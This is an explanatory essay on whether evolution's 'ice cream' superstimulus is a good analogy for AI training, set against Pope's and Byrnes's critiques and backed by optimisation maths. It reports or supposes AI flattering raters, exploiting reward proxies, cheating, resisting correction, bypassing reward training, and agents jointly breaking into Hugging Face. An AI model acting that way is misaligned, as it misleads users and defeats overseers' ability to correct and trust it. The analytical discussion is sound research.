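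An attempt to remove the response could easily look more successful than it was. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that an image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. Retraining changes the weights, so the old images might stop working even if the retrained model were just as easy to exploit with new ones. To find out, developers would have to optimise new images from noise against the new weights and see whether they could reach a comparable score. The Go researchers ran this kind of test by training new attackers against KataGo's improved defences, and the new attackers usually won.

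### Options that a more capable system would find

In the cases so far, an outsider searched for the superstimulus, but people invented ice cream themselves once they had farms, sugar refineries and freezers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a highly capable AI would likewise find its own equivalent of ice cream, but only after it had gained options that were absent from training.

The argument builds on the ambiguity between being helpful and winning approval, which the training data can't resolve. While the network has few options, this doesn't matter much, because helping is usually the easiest way to win approval. New abilities give the network more options, and it may find one that wins far more approval without helping at all.

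A network can start exploiting its proxy when it considers more options, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one option in a million is an exploit that satisfies the proxy better than any honest option does, and that the network takes the best option it finds. If it considers 1,000 options, the chance that an exploit is among them is about 0.1 per cent. If it considers a million, the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is almost certain. A developer who tested the network only with 1,000 options would have seen almost nothing to penalise.

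The argument needs another step to show that correction would come too late. A capable system's new options may include ways to stop its developers from changing it, or its first serious exploit may do harm that later training can't repair. The ice cream example supports neither claim. People eat ice cream openly, and an observer who wanted them to eat nourishing food would have noticed the problem as soon as ice cream parlours opened. Many people also accept help with their cravings, including drugs that reduce appetite. This part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case therefore rests on their separate reasons for expecting an AI to resist correction.

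### Logging failures and training again

One participant in an online debate about the ice cream example replied that a system does not need to learn while deployed. Developers could record every event the system failed to predict, along with what happened instead, and pool the records from all its copies. They would use the records to improve a simulator, retrain the system in it on behaviour that serves their intentions, and release a new version. Another participant added that developers can pause at roughly human ability until they have solved the remaining problems, and can use well-behaved systems to help.

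A log of failed predictions would miss the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. If a network flatters a user to win approval and gets it, its prediction was correct. The log therefore also has to include outcomes people did not want, and someone has to recognise them. OpenAI had plenty of data on how users responded to its flattering update, but the thumbs-up ratings favoured the flattery.

With a better log, wide release would help developers find rare exploits. A developer might never see an exploit in testing if it occurs in one conversation in ten million, but 500 million conversations a week would produce about 50 cases. Developers can already find some rare failures, as Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 showed.

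Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with those who favour retraining about whether small failures come before large ones, and whether developers can undo the large ones. Those who favour retraining assume that a flawed preference will show up in many minor cases while the system is still weak, as flattery did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive exploit to depend on abilities that a weaker system lacks, so the minor cases might differ from it or might not occur.

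Events in 2026 partly support both sides. METR caught one of OpenAI's models cheating unusually often a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's finding was the right general kind of warning, but it did not prevent the break-in.

Reversibility matters because developers using this method learn from failures, so some failures must happen first. Suppose developers must see 50 failures before they understand a problem well enough to fix it, and each failure has a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the chance per failure is 0.01 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. Restoring old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, repairs the model but does not undo harm it has already caused.

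The calculation also treats the failures as independent. Copies of a network share the same weights, so an option that triggers the failure in one copy will probably trigger it in the others, and they may all meet it at about the same time. More than half of the agents that had found a way to communicate joined the attack on Hugging Face. Failures that happen together are easier to notice but give developers less time between the first case and the worst.

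### How much released models learn

The retraining reply depends on weights changing only when developers decide to change them, which is still how companies usually run language models in late 2026. During a conversation, a model's activations (the temporary values it computes as it processes text) change, but its weights do not. The Qwen models in the repeated-choice test learned within 100 rounds which option led to the euphoric images. If they learned this only from the record of earlier rounds, as is usual in such tests, they would lose that knowledge when a new conversation began, and the images would leave no lasting craving.

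A model can still pass on what it finds. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages and files, so one agent's discovery could reach others without further training. Notes that a model saves for later sessions could spread an exploit in the same way. Developers can read or delete these notes far more easily than they can find a habit in the weights.

New versions also arrive much faster than human appetites change. Claude Opus 5.5 followed Claude Opus 5 by about two months, but a widely used model holds a huge number of conversations in that time.

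Developers would lose much of this control if they let models update their own weights from experience after release. Another participant in the online debate argued that developers would then be in the same position as evolution, having chosen the mechanism that assigns reward but no longer choosing which actions it rewards. An exploit that the mechanism rewarded would become more common with every update, possibly before anyone had noticed it. Retraining in batches avoids this because people can inspect the new data and test the new weights before release. However, the system then cannot permanently learn from its work between releases, and companies may become less willing to accept that limit as they give their systems longer tasks.

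## Genes, reward circuits and network weights

Natural selection shapes people's behaviour only through the genes that build a learning brain, while gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, argues that because of this difference, we can learn almost nothing about training networks from the ice cream example. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes the outlook worse.

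### From a gene to a craving, and from a weight to an output

Genes influence a person's taste for sugar in several stages. Some genes encode a protein on the tongue that binds to sugar. Others guide the growth of the brain, including the nerves that run from the tongue and the circuits that make their signals rewarding. A baby therefore likes sweetness without having learned to. More specific preferences develop later. When a child eats ice cream, her reward circuitry responds and the connections between her neurons change, making her more likely to repeat whatever led to the ice cream. Eventually she knows which shop sells it and asks to go there, although no gene encodes the shop. Selection acts only at the end of this chain, when carriers of one genetic variant leave more descendants than carriers of another.

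Weights affect a network's output more directly than genes affect behavior. The network converts a prompt into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, combines the results and passes them on. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights themselves, with no stage of development between weights and output like the one between genes and a working brain.

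In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope matches the two routes level by level.

| Level | In a person | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

The training code specifies how the layers connect, how to compute the error or reward, and how the weights change in response. Pope therefore compares the genome to this code, not to the weights as is usual. He accepts that the genome directly sets up the circuits that regulate the heartbeat, and probably those for reflexes such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. But he thinks that people learn their values during their lives, and that genes influence those values mainly through the reward circuitry.

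Researchers disagree about how much of human behaviour comes from learning. In *natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes repeats his view that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime. He contrasts this with a school, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives such learning a smaller role. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school and thinks this explains some of their disagreements with others about AI.

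One argument for the learning view is that a concept such as death probably doesn't have a predictable location in every brain, so a gene can't directly attach fear to it. But some preferences need no such concept. A greylag goose presumably tries to roll in a giant egg the first time it meets one, without any earlier reward for doing so, and a jewel beetle needs no practice to respond to a beer bottle. In these animals, the genes specify the response fairly directly, and the animal later meets a new stimulus. Pope's account of learning therefore fits human food preferences much better than the original examples of superstimuli.

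### Two-level optimisation

An optimisation has two levels when a slow outer process adjusts the settings of a faster inner one. In the human case, let *g* stand for a person's genes, *E* for the experiences of one lifetime, and *θ* for the connections in the resulting brain. Then

θ = Learn(g, E)

Selection changes *g* only according to how the resulting *θ* affects reproduction. Because *θ* also depends on *E*, people with the same genes will develop different brains in different surroundings. Supermarkets changed *E* greatly but hardly changed *g*. In a network, *θ* is the weights, which gradient descent changes directly.

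Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes for a single step, assuming two updates per second and a 20-year generation. Most of what that person learned disappears at death.

The "sharp left turn" of the title is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities, like the one humans made when they developed civilisation. Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on some of what they had learned. He calculates that culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived each generation. He thinks AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover, so he sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

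The imbalance matters for ice cream too, because the outer process, natural selection, cannot correct a bad diet during a person's life. To recreate this situation, Pope says, developers would have to build an inner learner whose own objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and then let it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible idea even for someone who cares only about capability. One published two-level method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's work.

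A reader of Pope's essay objected that training on very long chains of reasoning comes close to meeting his conditions. In this kind of RL, a model may write many thousands of words before it answers, and the reward may depend only on the answer. A batch of 1,000 attempts at 50,000 words each would contain 50 million words of reasoning between weight updates. That ratio is lopsided, but the same weights produce every word and the next update changes them, whereas natural selection never changes what a brain has learned. Developers can also read the reasoning and stop the run.

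### Pope's argument about ice cream

Pope accepts the usual evolutionary story and follows it all the way to the shop:

1. Selection left people with reward circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt, in ways that also depend on hunger and mood.
2. A modern person tries ice cream, and this circuitry responds.
3. The person becomes more inclined to find and eat ice cream.
4. Companies can make money from foods that have this effect, so they develop more of them.

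The second and third steps are ordinary reinforcement learning. Somebody who looked only at a record of the person's actions and rewards would see "ate ice cream" followed by "reward" and predict that the person would come to like ice cream. Pope puts "misgeneralised" in quotation marks for this reason. In machine learning, the word refers to a system that wrongly applies what it learned in training to a new situation, whereas this person learned to like ice cream by eating it.

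Pope next argues that each modern person starts life as a fresh copy of the learning system and learns from modern data. A distribution shift happens to a single system, but modern people did not grow up on the savannah and then move to the modern world. Ancestral humans were rewarded for pursuing gazelles and modern humans are rewarded for pursuing ice cream, so it is no surprise that the two groups want different things. Pope adds that two systems trained on different data usually differ more than a single system does when it meets both kinds of data. If we treat our evolutionary past as our training, we will expect networks to be less stable than they are.

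Pope's remedy is therefore "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". If eating ice cream produced no reward, people wouldn't learn to seek it out. He doesn't claim that this is easy, since developers often use learned reward models without knowing exactly what those models reward. He claims only that ordinary reinforcement learning theory describes the problem, and that the ice cream example gives no reason to think developers need an entirely new approach.

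In the discussion that followed, Pope distinguished bad behaviours that developers trained into a system, by rewarding them or providing examples, from those that arose in some other way. For example, the system might have concealed its aims during training, combined harmless skills into something harmful, or relied on a coincidence in the training data. Eating ice cream belongs in the first group, because training rewarded it. An AI that went wrong in the same way would already behave badly during training, where developers could see it. Pope thinks we can learn nothing from ice cream about the scenarios that worry people most, in which a system behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

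Pope also argues that people do not care about inclusive genetic fitness itself because ancestral humans had no concept of it, so selection could not favour reward circuitry that led people to value it. He compares instilling that value through evolution to landing a plane at a particular airport by only shaping the fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. AI systems, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

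That last difference shows that training could make a network value the right thing, but not that it will. The network might use its concept of human values only to predict what people will approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting what a drunk person will say, which doesn't require becoming drunk.

The claim about fresh systems is easier to test, because we could offer modern food to an adult who grew up without it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but an anthropologist's guess that the Ache would love a Big Mac suggests that people don't need a modern childhood to enjoy one. Pope's account could still fit that result. The forager would not crave a Big Mac before the first bite, and would develop the craving because that bite was rewarding. But modern training could not explain why the first bite was so rewarding, so that explanation would have to come from the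 genes.

### Whether the reward circuitry itself misfires

The main objection from several of Pope's readers was that the ice cream example shows a gap between people and what selection favoured, not between people and their own reward circuitry. One of them gave an example of a failure at the level Pope was discussing. A child who learned from ice cream that licking cold things is pleasant might lick a metal pole in winter and get stuck. Eating ice cream involves no such mistake, because it does set off the reward circuitry.

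On this view, the failure had already happened once selection had produced that circuitry. With ancestral diets, a response to nourishing food and a response to sugar and fat led people to the same meals, so selection could not favor one over the other. A developer's training examples can be ambiguous in the same way.

Pope replied that the history of a person's ancestors is not part of that person's training data. He also thinks it doesn't matter what evolution "intended". Developers, unlike evolution, can choose a network's training data and decide which actions to reward.

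The critics asked about learning, and this point about control leaves their question unanswered. A human lifetime is the better guide to how a network responds to the rewards it gets. The taste for sugar is a relevant example of how a reward mechanism can misjudge unfamiliar cases, because selection fitted it to one range of foods and it now responds to another. A reward model similarly has to score answers that nobody has judged.

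One critic accepted that inner alignment has not failed when a system does what earns reward. He still expected developers to reward things they don't want, because they would choose a simple reward over a correct one. Pope's reading therefore makes eating ice cream look more like reward hacking. The eater gets a high score from her own reward circuitry, much as a flattering model gets one from careless raters.

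Another critic asked what would detect, at the moment of eating, that ice cream did not deserve a reward. Pope answered that he was not proposing a method, only denying that the example shows a special kind of failure. His remedy is sound, but developers must still detect bad behaviour, and raters can miss it, as OpenAI's did when they gave flattery a thumbs-up.

A different objection, from a comment on Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, is that developers might never reward a bad action in training and still release a system that finds one later, just as people eventually found ice cream. But people were still learning when they found it, whereas a network with fixed weights gets no reward for a new action and learns no lasting habit from it. The network will choose the action only if its training already inclines it to. Language models' preference for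 certain optimised images shows that this can happen, but Pope would count it among failures that arise without direct reward, and the ice cream story as he tells it is not an example of those.

### What lifetimes of learning suggest instead

A human lifetime may be a better model of training than evolution is, though Pope rates it only modestly, saying that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar. The lifetime comparison is not obviously reassuring, because one critic of Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that human values are failures of inner alignment relative to the human reward system, and that such failures have happened billions of times.

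*Reward is not the optimization target* offers a way to define such a failure. It calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if the agent reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A system rewarded for eating pizza would meet this definition if it reliably chose the reward with no pizza over the pizza with no reward. Many people would not be reward optimizers in areas they care about. A parent who finds her child's company rewarding may well refuse a drug that would give her the same pleasure without the child.

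Pope similarly argues that the brain constantly learns to predict what the eyes will see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to predict perfectly. He later conceded that this overstates the case, because some people come to dislike unpredictable surroundings, but he still thinks people rarely place much value on accurate visual prediction for its own sake.

So learning from reward often attaches a system to things that accompanied the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and this point is central to their argument. A network rewarded for helping people might come to value helping them and not the reward, which would be a good outcome, but it might also come to value approval, a bad outcome, if approval accompanied the reward just as reliably. People form both kinds of attachment during their lives, but we can't tell from this which kind a given training method will produce.

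### Whether reading a prompt resembles a lifetime

One of Pope's critics proposed a different way to match the levels. A language model's long training might correspond to evolution, and the short period in which it reads and responds to a prompt might correspond to a person's lifetime. The weights would then replace the genes *g* in the formula above, and the conversation would replace experience *E*. A single set of weights can produce very different behaviour in different conversations, just as similar genes produce different people in different societies.

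If this matching is right, Pope's point about fresh systems is much weaker. A released model starting a new kind of conversation would resemble a modern child with ancient genes. Its developers would have chosen what it brings to the conversation, but would not supervise each thing it learns there.

The two differ greatly in scale, though. One participant in a related debate estimated that a person reads or thinks roughly 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. At that rate, a month comes to 1.2 million tokens and three years to about 44 million, so a million-token prompt would hold less than a month of experience. Another participant doubts that a model could learn an entirely new field from its prompt at all, because language models struggle with complicated material unlike anything in their pretraining.

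Human genes provide drives, and people learn most of their facts later, whereas pretraining puts facts and behavioural tendencies into the same weights before any conversation begins. The critic who proposed the matching thought this would probably make the problem harder, since it mixes knowledge with motivation. On the other hand, RL scores what a model does within individual conversations and changes its weights accordingly, while natural selection never operated on individual episodes of behaviour in this way.

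### A programmer in evolution's place

Like Pope, Byrnes compares a human lifetime to AI training. He also does not find the analogy with natural selection useful here, so he replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev, who lives on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to build humans with high inclusive genetic fitness.

Ev begins with a powerful learning algorithm so that her humans can learn how the world works. The algorithm needs a reward function, and she has a sensible reason for each part she gives it. Injury causes pain, which people learn to avoid. A detector on the tongue makes sweet food rewarding, and another system adjusts that reward according to hunger. She tests the humans on the savannah, fixes some problems, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

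Human drives have led to many behaviors that seem strange given why those drives evolved. People care about the position of Jupiter in the sky and about walking under ladders. Curiosity evolved because it led people to explore their surroundings, but they also explore video games without leaving the house. They invent ice cream and Coca-Cola. Some dislike their evolved drives and change them, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or Adderall to improve their attention.

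In this story, Ev represents AI programmers, learning within a lifetime represents AI training, and adult humans represent the trained systems. Byrnes expects that some AI systems will eventually act on their own for long periods and invent new technologies without detailed human approval. Programmers should then expect to be surprised by what these systems come to care about, even if the programmers designed every part of the reward function.

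Byrnes's story avoids Pope's objection about levels, since nobody in it treats the savannah as a modern person's training. It also answers Pope's point that human designers are more intelligent than evolution, because Ev is a thoughtful engineer. But Byrnes stipulates that Ev is surprised, so the story adds no evidence beyond human history itself. We don't know how much a real designer would have foreseen, and one who had just installed a sugar detector could easily have worried about concentrated sugar.

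The story also depends on Ev leaving her humans alone. If she had returned every few months, she could have adjusted the sweet-food detector soon after the first ice cream parlour opened. The disagreement between Pope and Byrnes therefore depends on Pope's third condition, that the learner runs without supervision. Byrnes says his argument concerns the kinds of AI he expects. It applies better to a system that keeps learning from built-in drives after release than to a language model whose weights stay fixed until the next version.

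### How directly training acts on behaviour

Some critics of the evolutionary comparison go further and say that gradient descent works directly on a network's associations, reflexes and decisions, and that anyone who controls the data and the rewards can mould its internal circuits as desired. A participant who defended the comparison called this much too strong, and the way an update is calculated supports his objection.

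In a simple form of RL, the network produces an answer, receives a reward *R*, and changes each weight *w* by

η · R · ∂(log p)/∂w

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to its answer and *η* is the step size. The derivative gives the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the reward determines how far to move. Nothing in the formula represents why the answer was good. It strengthens whatever in the network contributed to the answer.

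A small example shows what can go wrong. Let *h* be 1 if an answer helps the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let *a* be 1 if the answer pleases the rater. A network gives the answer with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uh + va)))

where the weights *u* and *v* measure how much it responds to helpfulness and to approval. If every answer it tries in training both helps and pleases, the two weights always receive the same update. Starting from zero, both might reach 2, at which point the network gives such answers 98 per cent of the time. It would then give an answer that pleases without helping 88 per cent of the time.

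A network with *u* = 4 and *v* = 0 would behave identically in training, but would give the pleasing, useless answer only half the time. No reward from that training data could distinguish the two networks. Developers can distinguish them by adding cases in which the helpful answer is not the pleasing one, provided that they think of such cases and judge them correctly. No such test was possible in the evolution of the taste for sugar. Training is therefore more direct than evolution in that it changes the weights behind a particular answer, but it still influences the reasons for the answer only indirectly.

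A learned reward model adds another step between people's judgements and the network's weights. The same defender of the comparison likened the reward model to the more hard-coded parts of the brain. It can be exploited, as taste can. If a reward model scores 1,000 equally good answers with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of half a point, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.6 points on average. Training will then favour whatever made that answer look good.

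Even so, developers control a reward model much more directly than natural selection controls taste. They train it on judgements of individual answers, whereas selection favoured taste receptors only through their effect on the number of descendants. Developers can also monitor the reward during training and retrain the reward model if it starts giving high scores to nonsense.

People also have their reward circuitry for life, so new foods can keep creating new cravings, whereas a language model is usually released without its reward model. One critic of Pope warned that this separation lets somebody build a well-trained language model into a larger system with a different goal. The critic added that an AI with programming skills might remove or bypass its reward training far more easily than people can alter their reward circuitry.

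### The genomic bottleneck

Selection also has much less room to store information in the genome than gradient descent has in a network's weights. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the units of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that much of the genome is repetitive.

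A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome is therefore too small to contain a wiring diagram and has to contain compact rules for growing a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in a 2019 paper on what designers of neural networks could learn from animal brains. In later experiments, he and his colleagues trained a small network to generate the starting weights of a much larger one, which could then do its task fairly well with little or no training. So a small genome can pass on useful abilities if a compact rule can describe them.

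A 2026 critique of the evolutionary comparison argues that no genome could make an organism reliably grow up to want something highly abstract, whatever its environment. If so, evolution's failure to make people want fitness would be weak evidence about whether training can give a network a particular goal. It would be relevant to developers who tried to instil values by choosing only a network's architecture and learning rules, but no developers do this.

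Yudkowsky and Soares draw a darker conclusion from the same bottleneck. They note that our ancestors did better if others saw them as honest and friendly. One way to look honest is to know exactly when a lie is safe, but a complete guide to lying would not fit into a handful of genes. Our ancestors also had to look honest long before they were intelligent enough to work out when a lie was safe. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution, and selection sometimes produced them.

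A network is under much less pressure to find the simple solution. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times the capacity of the genome. That leaves plenty of room for the conversational patterns that Yudkowsky and Soares think could take the place of real friendship. They compare the network's training to being shut in a box and learning to predict conversations between aliens from trillions of examples.

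They support this picture by pointing out that Llama has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in sequence, so it can perform only about 500 sequential steps before it produces the next token. They guess that the model consists largely of many shallow patterns that overlap and interact. They call this a wild guess, and by August 2025 they thought newer models seemed less shallow.

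Comparing the weights with the genome makes the contrast look larger than it is. In Pope's table, the weights correspond to the connections in a brain, which also store a huge number of patterns. A con artist has as small a genome as everyone else, but has learned in detail when a lie is safe. The bottleneck limits the drives people inherit, but it doesn't stop them from learning to imitate friendship. Pope made a similar reply to an earlier version of the argument. He sees no particular reason to expect evolution to find simpler solutions than gradient descent, which already has a strong bias towards simplicity. He also thinks the comparison is probably invalid, because evolution adjusts a learning process while gradient descent adjusts what a system has learned.

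A small genome does not guarantee friendliness either. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs, although lions pass through much the same bottleneck. They attribute human friendship to our ancestors' particular circumstances as well as to the limits of the genome. Because only one species fits this explanation well, we can't tell how much the bottleneck contributed to human friendliness.

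More capacity and more data can also lead a network to learn a general rule instead of a collection of shortcuts. Pope cites an experiment on RoBERTa, an earlier language model, in which the fine-tuning examples fitted both a linguistic rule and a superficial cue. With enough pretraining, the model generalized according to the linguistic rule. But a model that has learned a good general concept of helpfulness from human text has also learned one of approval, and ordinary ratings may fit both.

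## How finely each process can adjust behaviour

A network can store far more detail than a genome, but training can use that capacity only if it can adjust the details separately. Gradient descent does this, whereas natural selection spreads or eliminates whole genetic variants, and much of the result depends on chance. The critics conclude that training should therefore leave fewer unintended drives, but this follows only if the fine adjustments also serve what developers want.

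### Three update rules

Natural selection, gradient descent and evolution strategies (ES) all make small changes according to a score. ES trains a network by trial and error, without computing gradients.

| Process | Change in one step | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Δz = Gβ | A population's average traits |
| Gradient descent | θ ← θ − η∇L | A network's weights |
| Evolution strategies | θ ← θ + (α/m) Σ Zᵢεᵢ | A network's weights |

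The formula for selection, which the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979, extends the breeder's equation to several traits at once. The list *z* holds the population's average for each trait, and Δ*z* is the change in those averages over one generation. For each trait, the selection gradient *β* gives how much relative fitness rises when that trait increases and the others stay the same. *G* is a table of genetic variation, with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal. The other entries measure how much the genes for one trait also affect another.

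In the earlier sweet-tooth example, the liking for very sweet food (*β* = −0.05, heritable variance 0.3) fell by 0.015 standard deviations per generation. Suppose that selection also favours an appetite for fruit equally strongly (*β* = +0.05). If different genes affect the two traits, the first result stands. If many genes affect both, giving a covariance of 0.24, the change is

0.3 × (−0.05) + 0.24 × 0.05 = −0.003

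The correction is now five times slower, because selection can't easily reduce one appetite without reducing the other.

Gradient descent updates all the weights at once using the rule *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*, where *θ* is the list of weights, *η* is the step size, and ∇*L* is the list of slopes of the error *L*, one for each weight. Every weight therefore gets its own correction. Many practical versions also adjust the step size separately for each weight.

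ES makes *m* copies of the network and adds a different set of small random changes to each. The changes to copy *i* are *σεᵢ*, where *εᵢ* is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and *σ* sets their scale. The trainer scores every copy, and *Zᵢ* is how many standard deviations copy *i*'s score is above or below the average. The trainer then moves the original network's weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly, and *α* sets how far they move. Like selection, ES uses only the scores of whole variants, but it combines all the variants into a single network after every round.

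### When selection and gradient descent take the same path

Selection can follow a slope without anything computing it. Imagine that a parent and its mutated offspring compete for one place. The mutation changes their traits by a small random list *ε*, so the offspring's advantage is about ∇*f* · *ε*, where *f* is fitness. Suppose the offspring wins with probability

1/2 + k(∇f · ε)

where *k* measures how strongly fitness decides the contest. Opposite mutations are equally common, so the 1/2 cancels out on average. The other term produces an average change of *kσ*²∇*f*, where *σ*² is the variance of the mutations. That is a gradient step with a step size of *kσ*².

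A contributor to an online debate proved results of this kind for three simple models of selection, one of which allows several mutations to spread through the population at once. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves a similar result for a single network that mutates at random and keeps each mutation with a probability that depends on its effect. The match with gradient descent becomes exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero, but numerical experiments also show a match for mutations of ordinary size.

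A critic of the online proof objected to the word "equivalent". When gradient descent uses a batch of examples, its random errors come from the choice of examples, so the errors in two weights that respond to the same feature are correlated. In the simple model of selection, the errors are independent. The critic added that almost any method that tries small random changes and favours the better ones will follow the slope on average, because nothing else distinguishes one direction from another. In reply, the author accepted that the noise differs but thought this did not matter for the comparison.

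Living populations also break the conditions of these proofs:

- Mutations and existing variants don't affect all traits equally, so *G* pulls a population away from the steepest slope.
- Some effects are large. The *ADH1B* variant that makes drinkers flush changes their response to alcohol substantially in one step.
- Fitness depends on what other organisms do. Cuckoos and their hosts keep changing the slope for each other.
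- Some genes spread by getting into more than half of their carriers' eggs or sperm, even if they do the carriers no good.
- The match holds for an average over many repeats, but each population evolves only once.

Gradient descent's greater precision can't help when a proxy and the intended rule fit every training case equally well, because the slope between them is zero. Selection never taught geese an upper limit on egg size, and gradient descent on real goose eggs wouldn't teach a network one either.

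### The smallest effect that selection can act on

A difference that does affect the score may still be too small for selection. A helpful mutation starts in one person, who may die young or have no children for unrelated reasons. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura gave the probability that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone as approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here *s* is the advantage in relative fitness from one copy of the mutation. *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence. It is usually well below the actual number of individuals. A mutation with no effect on fitness spreads to everyone with probability 1/(2N), because the population has 2N copies of the gene and each is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies.

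Biologists often treat an effect on fitness of 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size, as the rough boundary between selection and chance. A common estimate of *N* for ancestral humans is 10,000, which puts the boundary at 0.00005. Carriers of a mutation with that advantage would have 20,001 children for every 20,000 that the same number of non-carriers had. Such a mutation is about 2.3 times as likely to spread as one with no effect, while a mutation with a tenth of the advantage is only 1.1 times as likely. A mutation with a disadvantage of 0.00005 still spreads about a third as often as a neutral one.

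Suppose a mutation made people lose their appetite for honey once they had eaten enough of it. If gluts of honey were so rare that the mutation saved only one child in 50,000, its selective advantage would be 0.00002, and whether it spread would depend mostly on chance. People could therefore keep an unlimited appetite for honey even if a limited one was slightly better for survival.

The boundary applies to single mutations, not to whole traits. Many nearly neutral variants can together produce a noticeable difference in appetite, and selection can act on that difference. In the simpler sweet-food example, selection lowers the average liking for sweet food by 0.015 standard deviations per generation. If *N* were 10,000, chance would typically move the average by about 0.005 standard deviations in either direction, and many of those movements would cancel out over time.

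Gradient descent has no comparable minimum. If one batch moves a weight the wrong way, the next can move it back, whereas a population that loses a useful mutation cannot regain it until it arises again.

The participant in an online debate who stressed how quickly developers can correct a network gives two more reasons why training can adjust behaviour more finely than selection. A person has zero, one or two copies of a genetic variant, whereas a weight can take almost any value. Training also combines the corrections from many attempts in the same weights, while sex combines useful mutations much less efficiently. If a mother has one copy of a helpful mutation and a father has one copy of a different one, only a quarter of their children, on average, will inherit both.

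The point about whole copies is weaker, because a trait that depends on thousands of genetic variants can change almost smoothly. Pooling seems more important, because after a batch of 1,000 attempts the next version of the network contains corrections from all of them, while a child inherits genes from only two parents.

Another participant argued that gradient descent can build mechanisms whose parts are useless alone because it changes many weights at once, while natural selection needs every change to be useful by itself. Someone replied that a mutation can also have many effects, and that gradient descent also favours only changes that help immediately.

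A small example shows how far each is right. Suppose a mechanism adds *a* × *b* to a network's score, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of its two parts. If both are zero, a small change to either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so gradient descent never starts to build the mechanism. But networks begin training with small random weights. If *a* and *b* both start at 0.005 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies them by 1.1, and both reach 1 after about 56 steps. If *a* × *b* were added to an organism's fitness instead, a mutation that doubled one part from 0.005 would add only 0.000025. That is half the boundary for a population of 10,000, so the mutation would spread or disappear mostly by chance.

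Gradient descent can develop a mechanism from an initial effect too small for natural selection to act on. The mechanism could be an ability that developers want or an exploit.

### Thirty random directions

Researchers can use evolution strategies (ES) to compare coarse and fine optimisation on the same networks. Each ES step combines the random weight changes it tried, so 30 trials give it at most 30 independent directions, however many weights the network has. In a network with 7 billion weights, those directions capture almost none of the gradient, so the step is nearly at right angles to it.

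Many researchers therefore expected ES to fail on large models. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more trials per step for networks with only millions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used 30 trials per step to train language models with billions. The paper compared ES with several RL methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. ES beat every RL method on all seven models tested. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, solved 60.5 per cent of the puzzles after training with ES, compared with 43.8 per cent after training with the best RL method.

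Such a coarse step can work because it is repeated. In a simplified case where the score depends on just one direction, a step with 30 trials also moves the network by accident in every other direction, typically by about 18 per cent (1/√30) of the intended movement. Over many steps the intended movements add up while the accidental ones partly cancel, so after 100 steps the typical accidental movement in any one direction is only about 2 per cent of the total intended movement. But summed over billions of directions, the accidental movement is still very large.

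Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured it in a model with 4 billion weights. They compared ES with GRPO, a gradient-based RL method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their theory, the total distance moved at random is

α√(dT/m)

where *d* is the number of weights and *T* the number of steps. With *α* = 0.00075, 100 steps and 30 trials per step, this comes to about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, and GRPO moved only 1.00 on the same task. About 88 per cent of the weights barely changed under GRPO, compared with less than 4 per cent under ES.

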